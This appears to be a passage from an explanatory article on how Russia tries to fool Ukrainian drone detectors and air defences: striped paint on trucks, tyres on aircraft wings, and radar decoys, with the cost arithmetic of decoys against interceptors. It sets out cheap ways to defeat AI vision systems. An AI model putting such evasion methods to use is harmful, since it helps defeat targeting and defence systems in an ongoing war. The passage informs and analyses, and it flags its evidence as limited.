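The war in Ukraine is a public example of this contest. In mid-2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted with bold black and white stripes. Ukraine was then using drones against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Russia is the attacker here because it is trying to mislead the drones' perception system, and Ukraine is the defender.

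RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, asked two specialists about the stripes. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes a truck unlike the images the model learned from. Unlike a computed attack, this method needs no gradient, substitute model or knowledge of the drone's software, so its development cost is close to zero.

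Some experimental evidence suggests that stripes could affect the detector on Ukraine's drones. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, even a random pattern on a car's roof had much of the effect on detection that a computed one did. But those tests used patterns other than stripes and a different detector.

The photographs show that the stripes exist, but their purpose is something outside experts have inferred. The inference is reasonable, since the stripes make a truck easier for people to see. No public measurement shows how well the stripes worked. That would require comparing how often drones detected or hit striped and plain trucks under similar conditions.

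AI's role in the strikes also limits what the stripes could achieve. The American-made Hornet, one of the drones in use, reportedly costs 6,000 dollars and steers itself into a target that an operator has selected and AI may have flagged. Some experts believe that the Hornet can also find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation for military technology, said that a human always authorises the strike. Paint might therefore stop the software from flagging a truck or disturb the drone's final approach, but it would hardly fool an operator who is already looking at the truck. People still fly most combat drones remotely, according to an article from The Economist that Infobae republished in Spanish.

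Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. The defender would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. RFE/RL found one sign that this had begun, a photograph of a Russian truck with black and white swirls. The truck's crew may just have painted it differently, so the photograph does not show that Ukraine had retrained its models or that the stripes had stopped working.

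The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. The Economist's article reports a stronger claim from Brave1, that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 has an interest in making these claims and gave no figures for either, so outsiders cannot compare how fast Ukraine adapts with the days or weeks that Zhang and colleagues estimated.

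Defenders could shorten the cycle by training the model on new patterns before the enemy uses them. Software can draw stripes, swirls and random patterns onto existing pictures of trucks, much as Wang and colleagues put random patches on cars. This might make the model less likely to fail on any single new pattern, although it would not cover every possibility.

Retraining can also put civilians on the road at risk. De Cubber pointed out that a military model must stay tightly constrained, so that one trained on military buses does not start to report school buses. Civilian and military trucks share the roads that Ukraine attacks. If engineers train a model to accept trucks in any colour or pattern, it may report more civilian ones. If they train it to treat stripes as a sign of a military truck, the Russians could paint stripes on a worthless vehicle as a decoy.

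Russia has used other simple methods. In 2023, pictures showed its aircraft parked with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remark is the closest thing to an official statement that such a trick works, but she was speaking about models in general and gave no test results.

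### Cheap decoys and expensive interceptors

The clearest price figures from the war are for radar decoys. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its air raids, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens the drone's radar echo so that it resembles that of an armed drone. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts their price below 10,000 dollars and cites media reports that they made up half of the drones launched. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

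Maurin took part in the fighting at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for them. He observed Russian soldiers reacting to a fake radio call, but acknowledges that his claim about how decoys affect automated classifiers is only a proposal.

Suppose 100 drones approach, half of them decoys, and the defender fires one interceptor at each. The 50 decoys cost Russia at most 500,000 dollars. If each interceptor costs 500,000 dollars, the defender spends 25 million dollars shooting down the decoys. With the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs 2,500 dollars, the defender spends 125,000 dollars. The cheaper interceptor removes most of the decoys' advantage even if the defender gets no better at recognising them, as long as it can reach and hit its target.

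Better recognition would save the rest, but the software could also make a more serious error by mistaking an armed drone for a decoy and letting it through. Each decoy it correctly ignores saves 2,500 dollars when the defender uses Stings. If an armed drone causes 250,000 dollars of damage, an invented figure, one such error cancels the savings from 100 correctly ignored decoys. With Stings available, the defender may do better to shoot at everything. If each interceptor cost 500,000 dollars, ignoring one decoy would save twice as much as the error costs, and a classifier that can tell decoys from armed drones would be far more valuable. Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy, so the decoy's makers, like the crews who paint trucks, would have to keep changing its signature.
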